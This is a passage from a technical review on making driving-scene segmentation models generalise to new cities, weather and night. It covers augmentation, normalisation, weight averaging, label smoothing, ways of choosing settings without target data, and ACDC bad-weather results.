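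Their full recipe, StyleMixDG, adds colour distortion and keeps 20 per cent of the images in their original style. They tested it on two networks of similar size with the same decoder. The scores are mIoU averaged over the three real datasets.

| Training | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source images only | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| With colour distortion | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| StyleMixDG | 40.7 | 40.0 |

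The transformer led by 3.7 points without these augmentations and trailed by 0.7 with all of them. The 2023 finding that architecture matters more than augmentation may therefore hold for mild augmentation but not for a strong recipe like this one.

Convolutional networks tend to rely heavily on texture, so they have more to gain from varied colours and styles. In *SETA*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that transformers also need augmentations that disturb local edges while preserving the overall shape. Their evidence comes from general image benchmarks, not driving data.

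Restyling also helps some classes much more than others. With a ResNet-50, StyleMixDG added 35.7 points for road and 13.7 for people, but only 3.4 for traffic lights, and the score for trains fell slightly. Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that it can damage small objects and classes that differ mainly in texture, so the gain in mIoU needs checking class by class.

### Removing feature statistics

Instead of training on many styles, an engineer can remove some style information inside the network. Instance normalisation does this for each channel of each image. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of a channel over all positions in that one image, it computes

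x̂ = (x − μ)/σ

The normalised value x̂ stays the same if a change in conditions turns every value x into sx + t, where s is positive and both s and t are constant across the image. Thin, uniform haze comes close to this. It multiplies each pixel's colour by a constant and adds some of the haze colour, and the first convolution turns that into a scale and a shift of each feature channel. Real fog is thicker in front of distant objects, so s and t vary across the image and normalisation removes only part of the effect.

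The same invariance can do harm deeper in the network, where the strength of a response matters. Suppose a channel responds to people, and its values at four positions are 0, 0, 0 and 10. Instance normalisation turns them into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. An image without people, where the values are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, gives the same result, so the next layer cannot distinguish a person from noise.

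Schwonberg and Gottschalk report that IBN-Net's developers found instance normalisation removed style information in early layers but was harmful in deep ones. The network therefore uses it in the early layers and keeps batch normalisation in the deeper ones.

Whitening also removes correlations between channels. If C is the covariance matrix of the channels over one image, it computes

x̂ = C^(−1/2)(x − μ)

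Full whitening gives every channel a variance of 1 and removes all correlations between channels. Some of these correlations reflect style, such as those caused by a colour cast that affects several channels at once. Others are useful, such as the one between a channel for wheels and a channel for car bodies, which respond together because cars have wheels.

RobustNet is designed to remove only the correlations that depend on style. It compares the covariance matrices of an image and a colour-altered copy, groups their entries by how much they differ, and penalises the absolute values of the entries that differ most. The penalty doesn't apply to correlations that the colour changes leave unaffected, so the method probably protects best against changes that resemble those colour changes.

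Zhong and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 on GTA5 and tested it on three real datasets. IBN-Net raised its average mIoU from 31.5 to 36.1, and RobustNet raised it to 35.4. Training on Synthia instead reduced the gains to 1.2 points for IBN-Net and 0.2 for RobustNet.

The baseline recipe can matter as much as either method. *Generalization by Adaptation* (Niemeijer, Schwonberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 38.8 for a ResNet-101 baseline trained on GTA5, slightly above the published results for IBN-Net and RobustNet in the same table. The decoders differ, so this doesn't show that normalisation is useless, but an engineer should compare normalisation with a well-tuned baseline.

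Most transformers have no batch normalisation layers to replace, but newer adapters for frozen backbones still use instance normalisation. Schwonberg and Gottschalk describe two, FADA and SET, that apply it to only part of the frequency information in the features. With DINOv2, they average 66.1 and 65.8, compared with 64.3 for Rein. They also differ from Rein in other components, so normalisation may account for only part of that lead.

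### Averaging weights and looking for flat minima

Near the end of training, the weights keep moving because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Averaging them removes some of that noise. The cheapest method keeps a running average, called an exponential moving average (EMA), and updates it after every step:

w̄ ← αw̄ + (1 − α)w

At α = 0.999, a step's influence halves after about 700 further steps. Kim and colleagues used this value in their off-road model, where it raised mIoU from 87.8 to 88.9 on held-out data from the training conditions.

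Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes an equal average of the weights from checkpoints saved late in a run, while the learning rate is constant or cyclical. SWAD averages the weights from every step between the point where the validation loss stops improving and the point where it begins to rise. A model soup averages the final weights of several fine-tuning runs. If the network contains batch normalisation, the engineer should recompute the stored statistics after averaging, because they were computed with the old weights.

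Suppose the loss near its minimum is roughly h/2 times the squared distance from that minimum. If new conditions move the minimum by a distance δ, the loss of a model left at the old minimum rises by hδ²/2. This increase is smaller when the minimum is flat, meaning h is small. Averaging the weights of two models near the same minimum gives a model whose loss is lower than the mean of their two losses. The difference is h/8 times the squared distance between them, with h measured along the line that joins them.

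Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for a flat region during training. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖)

Here g is the ordinary gradient. SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, so training takes about twice as long.

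Flatness alone is an unreliable guide, because halving the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the loss four times as curved in those weights. None of the driving studies cited here tests SWAD or SAM, so both are candidates for an experiment rather than defaults.

### Why averaged models need a shared start

Two networks can make identical predictions with their features in a different order. Suppose the first unit of network A detects shape and its second detects brightness, while network B has them the other way round. A's output uses only its first unit and B's uses only its second, so both networks rely entirely on shape. If we average their weights, each unit detects half shape and half brightness, and the output uses half of each unit, so half of the result comes from brightness.

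Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually keep their features in the same parts of the network, so averaging their weights still produces a usable model. Checkpoints from one run always share the same starting weights, but separate runs don't if their decoders are initialised with different random weights.

In *A Re-Parameterized Vision Transformer (ReVT) for Domain-Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, Termöhlen, Bartels and Fingscheidt (2023) fine-tuned three SegFormer transformers on GTA5, each starting with the same pretrained backbone and a different randomly initialised decoder. The individual models had a mean score of 44.3 mIoU on a development set of 500 Cityscapes images. Averaging only the weights of the backbones, which had started out identical, raised the score to 47.5. Averaging only the decoders lowered it to 31.5, and averaging both parts lowered it to 34.2.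 ReVT therefore averages the backbones and keeps one of the decoders.

Weight averaging can lower performance even when the models share a starting point. Averaging the backbones of three ResNet-101 models trained with SGD lowered their score from 34.7 to 31.9. With SegFormer's training settings, including AdamW and a much lower learning rate, averaging raised the score from 35.3 to 38.5. The backbones trained with these settings were most alike in their early layers, whereas those trained with SGD were most alike in their deeper layers, which may explain the different results.

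### ReVT on real streets

ReVT reports 47.3 mIoU for its small model and 50.1 for its mid-sized one, averaged over five datasets, one of which is held-out GTA5 data from the training domain. On the three real datasets alone, the small model scores 46.5, up from 41.6 for a single baseline model, and the mid-sized one scores 49.6, up from 44.4. On ACDC's bad-weather images, the mid-sized model's score rises from 34.4 to 41.4.

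These gains come from weight averaging and stronger augmentation together, and the ablation below separates the two for the largest model. PixMix blends the image with fractal pictures, and a bilateral filter smooths textures while keeping sharp edges.

| Augmentation | GTA5, one model | GTA5, averaged | Real streets, one model | Real streets, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flips or colour jitter | 69.0 | 69.7 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
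| Flips and colour jitter | 68.2 | 68.6 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| With bilateral filter | 68.0 | 68.5 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| With PixMix | 65.1 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 |
| With both | 64.3 | 64.9 | 48.6 | 50.5 |

Weight averaging raised scores on real streets by 1.7 to 2.8 points and helped slightly on GTA5. Stronger augmentation gave a larger gain on real streets but lowered the GTA5 score by almost four points. An engineer who looked only at held-out GTA5 images would keep the averaging and reject the augmentation.

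Giving each of the three models a different augmentation brought no clear benefit. The combination that Termöhlen and colleagues selected scored 50.2, compared with 50.5 for three models that all used PixMix and the bilateral filter. They selected it using Synthia and the 500 Cityscapes images, so Cityscapes was not wholly unseen, unlike BDD100K and Mapillary.

With the standard augmentation, averaging the backbones also scored higher than averaging the outputs of the three complete models (48.0 against 46.6) and took a third of the compute to run. Different architectures cannot be combined in this way, and Xu and colleagues found that averaging SegMAN with SegFormer made the results worse.

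Later methods score well above ReVT with the same SegFormer backbone. DIDEX, from Niemeijer and colleagues, averages 59.7 on the three real datasets. It uses an image generator to turn GTA5 frames into realistic street images, then treats these as unlabelled target images for a domain-adaptation method. The generator learned from real photographs, so real images still contribute indirectly.

Much of the 9.5-point lead over ReVT comes from parts of the method other than the generated images. HRDA, which trains at several resolutions, reaches 55.9 without generated images and at most 59.1 with them. Having the generator produce rain, fog, snow and different light made little difference in real bad weather, with ACDC scores of 46.9 before and 46.8 after. The researchers suggest that the generated weather may not be realistic enough.

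It is unclear whether averaging helps large pretrained backbones as much. In Zhang and Bottou's image-classification tests, averaging across runs did not improve a large vision transformer.

### Softer labels and mixed images

Label smoothing changes the training targets. With K classes and a strength of ε, the target for the correct class becomes 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other class gets ε/K. For the 19 Cityscapes classes and ε = 0.1, these are 0.905 and 0.005. The network can always lower its loss on ordinary labels by becoming more confident in the correct class, but with smoothing the loss rises once that confidence exceeds 0.905. This also limits the gaps between class scores.

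If a class is correct with probability p, the best prediction under label smoothing is (1 − ε)p + ε/K. The class with the highest p still gets the highest prediction, so smoothing improves accuracy only if it helps the network learn better features. It can improve or worsen calibration. Suppose a model is 97 per cent confident and 95 per cent accurate on familiar streets, but 92 per cent confident and 75 per cent accurate in fog. Applying the formula to its confidences gives about 88 and 83 per cent. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 17 points to 8 in fog, but grows from 2 points to 7 on familiar streets, where the model is now underconfident. The order of the pixels by confidence does not change, so smoothing of this kind would not make errors easier to pick out.

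Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = qx₁ + (1 − q)x₂ and ỹ = qy₁ + (1 − q)y₂

At q = 0.7, a pixel's label may be 70 per cent road and 30 per cent car. Like label smoothing, this discourages extreme confidence. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. In segmentation, the labels move with the pixels, so each pixel keeps a single class rather than a softened target. Pasting changes the surroundings of objects, which may reduce the model's reliance on context but can also teach it unrealistic layouts.

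PixMix, a related method, has been tested directly on driving. The fractal pictures it mixes in contain no road users, so the labels don't change. In the ReVT ablation it added 2.9 points on real streets, but that test did not measure calibration. Label smoothing and mixup both lower confidence, so an engineer who uses them together should check that the model is not underconfident on familiar streets.

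### What adds up, and in which order

The table compares how much two changes, alone and together, improve average mIoU on the three real datasets. The first three rows and the fifth use GTA5 as training data with a ResNet or SegFormer, and the fourth uses Synthia.

| First change | Second change | First alone | Second alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour jitter | Blur | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
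| Jitter and blur | AdvStyle | 4.5 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| IBN-Net | AdvStyle | 4.7 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| IBN-Net | AdvStyle | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| PixMix and bilateral filter | Backbone averaging | 3.4 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

The gains from IBN-Net and AdvStyle add up fully, although both methods deal with image statistics. The gains from augmentation and weight averaging mostly add up, while those from different augmentations overlap more. In Eisenhardt and colleagues' tests with a small ResNet, restyling with 10,000 paintings added 9.3 points, and colour distortion then added only 0.4 more. In the Synthia experiments, all ten pairs of augmentations did worse on Cityscapes than the sum of their separate effects. No single interaction was statistically significant, but the same result in all ten pairs is unlikely to be chance.

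These results suggest adding the methods in the order below, with a test on a withheld condition after each step.

1. Start with random crops and flips, and tune the learning rate with them in place. Flips need care where the side of the road or the text on signs matters.
2. Keep a running average of the weights from the start. It costs little more than one extra copy of the model, and the same run provides the unaveraged weights for comparison.
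3. Add moderate colour jitter and blur, one at a time. Check classes that depend on colour, and expect less from jitter with a transformer.
4. If the training data are synthetic or come from few places, add style mixing with a large pool of styles. Then test whether colour jitter is still worth keeping. Add simulated weather only if it improves results on real bad-weather images.
5. For a convolutional backbone with batch normalisation, try IBN-Net, then RobustNet's penalty. The backbone may need new pretraining because its layers have changed.
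6. Once the augmentation is settled, fine-tune the same pretrained backbone three times and average the backbones. This triples the training cost but leaves the cost in the vehicle unchanged.
7. Try label smoothing last, and judge it by calibration on both familiar and withheld conditions as well as by mIoU.

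## Choosing settings without data from the deployment conditions

A team doing domain generalisation can't measure how its runs score in the deployment conditions, so it usually picks the best run of a sweep by its score on held-out data from the training conditions. That score can point to the wrong setting, as GTA5 scores did for augmentation in the ReVT ablation and Synthia scores did for the learning rate in the DAFormer test.

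Choosing a checkpoint within a run has the same problem. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) tracked three methods during training on general image data and found that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly in the test domain. The researchers blame misleading cues that work in both the training and validation images, just as grey colour helps identify a road until it snows.

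### Three ways to choose

In pooled source validation, the team holds back part of the data from every training condition and picks the setting that scores best on the combined held-back data. In leave-one-domain-out validation, the team trains on all but one of the training conditions, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each condition. It then picks the setting with the best average score and retrains the model with that setting on all the training conditions. A target-selected result uses the setting that scores best on the test conditions themselves.

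Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz spell out what each method assumes. The table adds the cost for 20 configurations, three seeds and five training conditions. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the images.)

| Method | Assumption | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled source validation | Deployment data resemble the training mixture | 60 |
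| Leave-one-domain-out | Deployment is one more draw from the same population of conditions | 303 |
| Target-selected | Labelled deployment data are available | 60 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation multiplies the number of training runs by about the number of conditions. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that ordinary k-fold cross-validation has the same drawback, since it needs k runs per setting. Selecting settings on target data takes few runs, but the resulting score no longer measures performance in unseen conditions.

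### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. They ran plain training and eight specialised methods on seven image classification benchmarks, none of them from driving. They tried 20 random configurations of each method per test domain. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, which required training 45,900 networks.

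With pooled source validation, plain training averaged 67.0 per cent and the best specialised method 67.2. No method beat plain training by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. Plain training also beat the best earlier published averages on four of the benchmarks. Some of that lead came from a larger network and stronger augmentation, so tuning doesn't explain all of it.

The way of choosing made a larger difference than the method did. These are the averages for plain training:

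| Selection | All seven benchmarks | Without Colored MNIST | Terra Incognita |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled source validation | 67.0 | 69.5 | 47.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 68.7 | 46.2 |
| Target-selected | 68.9 | 70.7 | 52.7 |

Most of the gap between pooled and leave-one-domain-out validation comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of digits whose colours predict the label in two domains and mislead in the third. Without it, the gap is 0.8 points. Apart from Colored MNIST, target selection helped plain training most on Terra Incognita, where the gain was 5.5 points. Its domains are camera locations, which suggests that poorly chosen settings may reduce performance by a similar amount when the place changes.

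Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain-generalisation method is incomplete until its developers state how to choose its settings. They also asked researchers who choose settings using test-domain data to say so when reporting results, and to limit their access to the test domain. In their own experiments of this kind, they allowed 20 evaluations on the test domain per method and no early stopping.

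*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) partly contradicts the finding that nothing beats plain training. It compared ten methods under three kinds of pretraining, also on general images. SWAD, the weight-averaging method, came first with each kind of pretraining and beat plain training by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

### How test conditions leak into tuning

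A team can use target data without training on them. Mucsányi and colleagues list several ways to do this, including tuning on labelled target images, looking at target images before choosing a setting, and adjusting a method after reading benchmark scores. Their example is a paper on self-challenging, which mutes the features a network relies on most. The paper uses accuracy on the four PACS test domains to compare several ways of choosing which features to mute. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% without muting to 82.9% with the best variant.

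Self-challenging may still be useful. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it scored slightly below plain training when both used standard ImageNet pretraining, but came second of ten with both kinds of label-free pretraining. The original comparison couldn't establish whether it helps, because it used the same images for selection and for reporting results.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much target selection inflates a score. It added 0.07 to 1.26 points over pooled source validation with one test domain, and 0.04 to 0.72 points when a single setting had to serve three test domains. Driving segmentation papers usually report an average over three real datasets, which should reduce the inflation but not remove it. The inflation also depends on how many variants a team tries.

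### A frozen rule on fourteen new targets

Leave-one-domain-out validation looks more like deployment than pooled validation does, so it is tempting to combine them. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested one such combination. The pool held 64 configurations spread evenly over six settings: the learning rate of the output layer, the ratio of the backbone's learning rate to it, weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and AdamW's β₁. The rule worked as follows:

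1. Train all 64 configurations on the source domains with three seeds, and keep the 16 with the best pooled validation accuracy.
2. Train each of the 16 again without each source domain in turn, and test it on the missing domain.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest mean accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains.

A configuration that scores 80 on all three missing domains gets 80. One that scores 90, 85 and 70 has a higher mean, 81.7, but gets only 73.2 once the standard deviation across the domains, 8.5, is subtracted.

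Zaveri designed the rule on two benchmarks while looking at their target results, then froze it before training any models on two others. Zaveri compared the rule's choice with the winner of pooled validation, training each afresh with five matched seeds. The figures are differences in balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

| Benchmark | Targets | Wins and losses | Mean difference | Best and worst target |
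| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 4 | 2 and 2 | +0.44 | +2.7 and −0.7 |
| SVIRO, rendered vehicle interiors | 10 | 3 and 7 | −0.25 | +2.6 and −4.3 |
| Both, equally weighted | 14 | 5 and 9 | +0.10 | |

The 95 per cent interval for the overall mean is −0.69 to 0.96. In all 14 cases the rule found a configuration with a better robustness score on the source domains, but only five of those configurations did better on the target. The rule's extra step took 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 for pooled validation.

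This is evidence against adding the extra step by default, although the interval still includes a gain of almost a point, so the two ways of choosing may not be equally good. Tuning on source data can still help. Zaveri measured all 64 configurations on each of the eight targets used to design the rule, and the best beat the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points. The configuration chosen by pooled validation was on average 0.9 points below the best, compared with 2.1 points for the one chosen by the plain leave-one-domain-out average.

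One possible reason is that leaving out a domain also changes the training set. With three source domains, each trial model learns from two, and settings that suit two domains may not suit three. The experiments don't separate this from the other explanations.

The models were also very different from those in a driving system. Zaveri trained only the last block and the output layer of a small ResNet-18, for 200 steps and without augmentation. Accuracy stayed between 20 and 31 per cent on Terra Incognita, but was above 95 per cent on most SVIRO targets, where better settings could raise it only slightly. The SVIRO images show the inside of cars, so results on them aren't evidence about road scenes. The pool didn't vary augmentation, the setting for which driving studies have found the clearest conflict between source and target scores.

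### How driving papers choose

Termöhlen and colleagues write, without giving a count, that most domain-generalisation methods for segmentation base their design decisions on the official validation sets of the target datasets. The labels of some official test sets are secret, so researchers report results on the validation sets instead, which Niemeijer and colleagues call common practice. Schwonberg and Gottschalk also use the validation sets in their comparison of published methods. Reporting on these sets leaves no separate images for choosing settings unless a team sets others aside.

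The table covers seven driving works that state or reveal how they chose.

| Work | Chose on | Reported target also used? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Domain Randomization and Pyramid Consistency* | Target images, according to Termöhlen and colleagues | Yes |
| *Semantic Self-adaptation* | WildDash, a separate set of road scenes | No |
| Schwonberg and colleagues | Synthia for checkpoints, Cityscapes for the best augmentations | Partly |
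| Termöhlen and colleagues | Synthia and 500 other Cityscapes images | Cityscapes only |
| Saito and colleagues, instance segmentation | Watercolour paintings, for the penalty strength | No |
| *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* | Not stated | Probably |
| SIFR | Target images | Yes |

These seven works were hand-picked, so they can't show how often researchers in the field choose settings without target data, but they do show that it is feasible. *Semantic Self-adaptation* (2022) describes choosing settings on WildDash and then testing one model on Cityscapes, BDD100K and the Indian dataset IDD. Termöhlen and colleagues criticise *Domain Randomization and Pyramid Consistency* (2019) for choosing checkpoints on target data, but that paper also recommends collecting a validation set that represents the possible targets.

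*Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports setting three values empirically to balance the training losses. It also gives the average score on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary for each value tried, and the values it uses have the highest average, 58.1 mIoU. Moving any one of them to the next value tried lowers the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while the whole method improves on its baseline by 3.2 points. A team that had to guess the values might therefore keep only part of the gain.

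Domain adaptation research has had the same problem. *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that some earlier studies chose settings using the same Cityscapes images on which they reported results, and that others didn't say how they chose them. It splits the official validation set in two. *Self-supervised Augmentation Consistency for Adapting Semantic Segmentation* (2021) proposes choosing settings on the validation set and reporting results from the official test server, whose labels are not public. Both methods avoid using the same images for choosing and reporting, but they still need labels from the target city to choose settings.

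For detection there is less to check. The released lidar configurations discussed earlier come with values and no record of how anyone chose them.

### Splitting by drive and place

Even pooled source validation fails if the held-out images show the training streets. A car records many frames per second, so a random split by frame puts near-copies of the same moment in both the training and validation sets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes finding near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, which gives similar images similar codes.

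Splitting by drive removes these copies, but different drives often follow the same roads. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path from its sensor data, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original training set and once on a set that shared no places with its test set, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. Three planners that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points higher when trained on the original set, while a planner without sensors scored only 1.5 points higher.

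The planner with the largest gap had an advantage of 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 points elsewhere, apparently because it had memorised places. Perception scores can fall too. On nuScenes, one model's detection AP dropped from 41.8 to 32.8 with a geographic split, although the test scenes also changed.

A sweep scored on familiar streets therefore rewards memorising them, and would probably favour too little regularisation.

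### When the seed matters more than the setting

Termöhlen and colleagues trained their baseline three times, changing only the seed. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0 points (to one decimal) on held-out images from GTA5, the source dataset, but 1.9 points on real street images from Cityscapes. Validation on source data therefore can't identify which of the three models performs best on Cityscapes.

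Suppose setting A scores one point higher than setting B on Cityscapes on average, and scores for each setting vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 1.9 × √2, or 2.7 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, B will score higher 36 per cent of the time. Averaging over five seeds per setting reduces this to 20 per cent, and reducing it to 5 per cent takes about 20 seeds per setting.

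In the ReVT ablation, PixMix alone averaged 46.5 over three seeds (standard deviation 0.3) on the Cityscapes images reserved for development, and PixMix with a bilateral filter averaged 46.2 (standard deviation 0.7). On the Cityscapes test images, the version with the filter scored higher, at 47.5 compared with 46.9. In Zaveri's confirmation, the better configuration varied across the five matched seeds on 11 of the 14 targets.

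The more configurations are compared, the more luck inflates the best score. If 32 configurations are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the best of the 32 will score about 3.9 points above average by luck alone. Its score then drops on fresh data, which may explain part of the drop from validation to test in the 2026 adverse-weather challenge that Xu and colleagues entered. With four configurations, each averaged over 12 independent runs, the margin due to luck shrinks to about 0.6 points. This is a good reason to shortlist configurations before testing them on withheld conditions.

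### A plan for six cities and three weather types

Suppose a team has labelled drives from cities A to F, each in clear weather, rain and fog, and wants to know how its model will do in a new city or new weather. Before tuning anything, it should set aside all images from city F and all fog images for the final test. It should also divide the map of each remaining city into training, validation and test regions, and assign each image according to the region where it was taken.

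| | Clear and rain | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test regions of cities A to E | Familiar conditions | New weather |
| City F | New city | New city and new weather |

When a drive crosses a border between regions, the team splits the recording there, as *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) recommends, and discards the nearby frames. The paper tests the effect of leftover overlap by removing test samples within 60 metres of a training sample. A camera on a straight road can see further than 60 metres, so a wider margin is safer. Someone outside the tuning team should keep the test images, because even looking at them can influence the team's choices.

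The tuning then runs as follows:

1. Draw up a shared pool of 32 configurations that vary the learning rates, weight decay, dropout and stochastic depth. Give half of them mild augmentation and half strong, and include the team's existing recipe. Fix the length of training and always use the last checkpoint.
2. Train each configuration on clear and rainy images from cities A to E with two seeds, and score it on the validation regions. Shortlist the best two with mild augmentation and the best two with strong. A single ranking could drop every configuration with strong augmentation, as source scores would have done in the ReVT ablation.
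3. Train the four again without each of the five cities in turn, and once without rain. Score each model on the missing condition, using only validation regions, so that it has never seen the streets.
4. Compare the winner of pooled validation with the configuration that did best on the missing conditions, using three more seeds. Write the rule for this step down beforehand. For example, the challenger replaces the pooled winner only if it leads on average and in at least five of the six missing conditions. If the two were equally good and the six results independent, luck would produce such a lead in five or more about 11 per cent of the time.
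5. Bring the chosen configuration and the existing recipe up to five seeds each, and score both once on the final test.

| Step | Configurations | Trainings per seed | Seeds | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled validation | 32 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| Missing conditions, shortlist | 4 | 6 | 2 | 48 |
| Missing conditions, two finalists | 2 | 6 | 3 more | 36 |
| Final models | 2 | 1 | 3 more | 6 |
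| Total | | | | 154 |

Running all 32 configurations on the six missing conditions with five seeds would take 960 runs. The plan uses only 84 runs for these conditions, but that is still over half of its 154 runs, and Zaveri's result gives no assurance that they are worth the compute. A team with less compute could use the missing conditions only to choose between mild and strong augmentation, running the best configuration of each with two seeds. That takes 24 runs instead of 84 and reduces the total to 94.

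The plan also leaves less data for training, because it excludes 8 of the 18 combinations of city and weather. After the final test, the team may want to retrain the chosen configuration on all the data, including the fog data. The test score then applies to the training method rather than to the exact model in the car.

To calculate a confidence interval for the difference in final scores, the team should resample the drives at random many times and recompute the difference each time, as Poh and colleagues do. They should resample whole drives because frames from one drive resemble each other. A release decision also needs enough drives, and that number has to be calculated separately. If the team changes a setting because the result is disappointing, city F and the fog images become development data, and the next final test needs a new city and new weather.

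## Testing camera models in bad weather and at night

Camera models usually lose far more accuracy at night than in fog, and a change in training can help in one condition but do nothing in another. A single score over all the bad-weather and night images in a final test can hide these differences.

### What weather does to an image

Fog scatters light on its way from an object to the camera. A standard physical model gives the colour of a pixel as

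I = J t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the colour without fog, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, a car 20 metres away keeps 67 per cent of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 14 per cent. Fog therefore mainly hides distant objects, which cover few pixels and hardly affect mIoU.

At night the sensor collects less light, so random noise makes up more of the signal. Headlights and street lamps overexpose whatever is near them. The sky is usually the brightest part of a daytime image and often one of the darkest at night. Glare from a low sun pushes pixels to their maximum value, which erases detail. Raindrops on the lens or windscreen blur patches of the image, and wet surfaces reflect light.

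Snow and rain also change how surfaces look. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, found the worst confusion among surfaces such as road, pavement and sky, which have no distinctive shape and which networks recognise mainly by texture. For example, wet pavement looks like road, and snow-covered grass looks like snow-covered pavement.

### Simulated weather as a substitute

Simulations reproduce only some of these effects. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) describes two common test sets made from Cityscapes photographs. Foggy Cityscapes adds fog using a physical model and the distance to each pixel, so the fog thickens with distance. Rain Cityscapes adds streaks and haze but does not make the road look wet.

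Darkness is harder to imitate. Xu and colleagues darken daytime images partly by raising each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power of up to 2.6. At 2.6, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.16 and 0.9 becomes 0.76. This step keeps the order of the values, so a bright sky remains the brightest part of the image. It also doesn't add headlights.

The usual set of synthetic test corruptions has 15 types, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five strengths. None imitates night, and the "brightness" corruption only makes images lighter. The strengths don't match real weather either. *GIFT* (2026) lists Cityscapes results in which synthetic snow cuts the AP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, from 42.2 to 2.2, and synthetic fog cuts it to 29.8. On real ACDC images, a Faster R-CNN trained on other data lost 16 per cent of its score in snow and nothing in fog.

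Synthetic corruptions are more useful for ranking models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared the ACDC scores of segmentation models trained on Cityscapes with their scores under the 15 corruptions at medium strength. The average score over all corruptions correlated very strongly with the ACDC score. Scores under synthetic snow alone also correlated strongly, but scores under fog and brightness correlated only weakly. In a companion study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), the score under the worst corruption correlated even more strongly with the ACDC score than the average did.

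Researchers choosing a regulariser still need real images of such conditions, although both papers conclude that collecting them is unnecessary. The correlation is across different architectures, some of which are better than others in all conditions. It doesn't show that a training change that raises the synthetic score also raises the real one, and a model trained on simulated snow may learn only that kind of snow. In the DIDEX experiments described earlier, training on generated bad weather left the ACDC score practically unchanged.

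The weak result for fog is also inconclusive, because the comparison used the overall ACDC score instead of the score on ACDC's fog images. Tests with synthetic corruptions are good enough to rule out weak models early, but the final choice needs tests on real images.

### From Cityscapes to ACDC

The standard bad-weather test for segmentation is to train a model on Cityscapes and evaluate it on ACDC. The table gives results collected in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, which introduced SIFR. The last column is the unweighted average of the four mIoU scores.

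| Method | Backbone | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBN-Net | ResNet | 63.8 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 21.2 | 46.3 |
| RobustNet | ResNet | 64.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 24.3 | 48.6 |
| CMFormer | Transformer | 77.8 | 67.6 | 64.3 | 33.7 | 60.9 |
| HGFormer | Transformer | 69.9 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Rein | Foundation model | 79.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 55.9 | 69.6 |
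| FADA | Foundation model | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 57.4 | 71.5 |
| SIFR | Foundation models | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 | 72.8 |

Every method scores lowest at night. The best night score, 57.9, is below the fog scores of the two ResNet methods. CMFormer leads HGFormer by 7.9 points in fog but trails it by 19.0 at night, so a team that tested the two only in fog would pick the weaker one for night driving.

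The table can't show what any regulariser contributes, because the backbone changes along with the method. Rein scores 31.6 points higher than RobustNet at night and 15.2 points higher in fog. The three methods with foundation models differ much less, and Rein and SIFR are 2.0 points apart at night. Even these gaps don't come from regularisation alone. The SIFR paper has no ablation of its modules on ACDC, so their effect in bad weather is unknown.

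A model that does well in new cities may still do badly in bad weather or at night. WildNet, another ResNet method, scores about the same as RobustNet on BDD100K and Mapillary (54.9 and 54.7 on average). On ACDC it scores only 41.2 in fog and 12.7 at night, although a difference in set-up may explain part of that gap.

### Adding unlabelled bad-weather images

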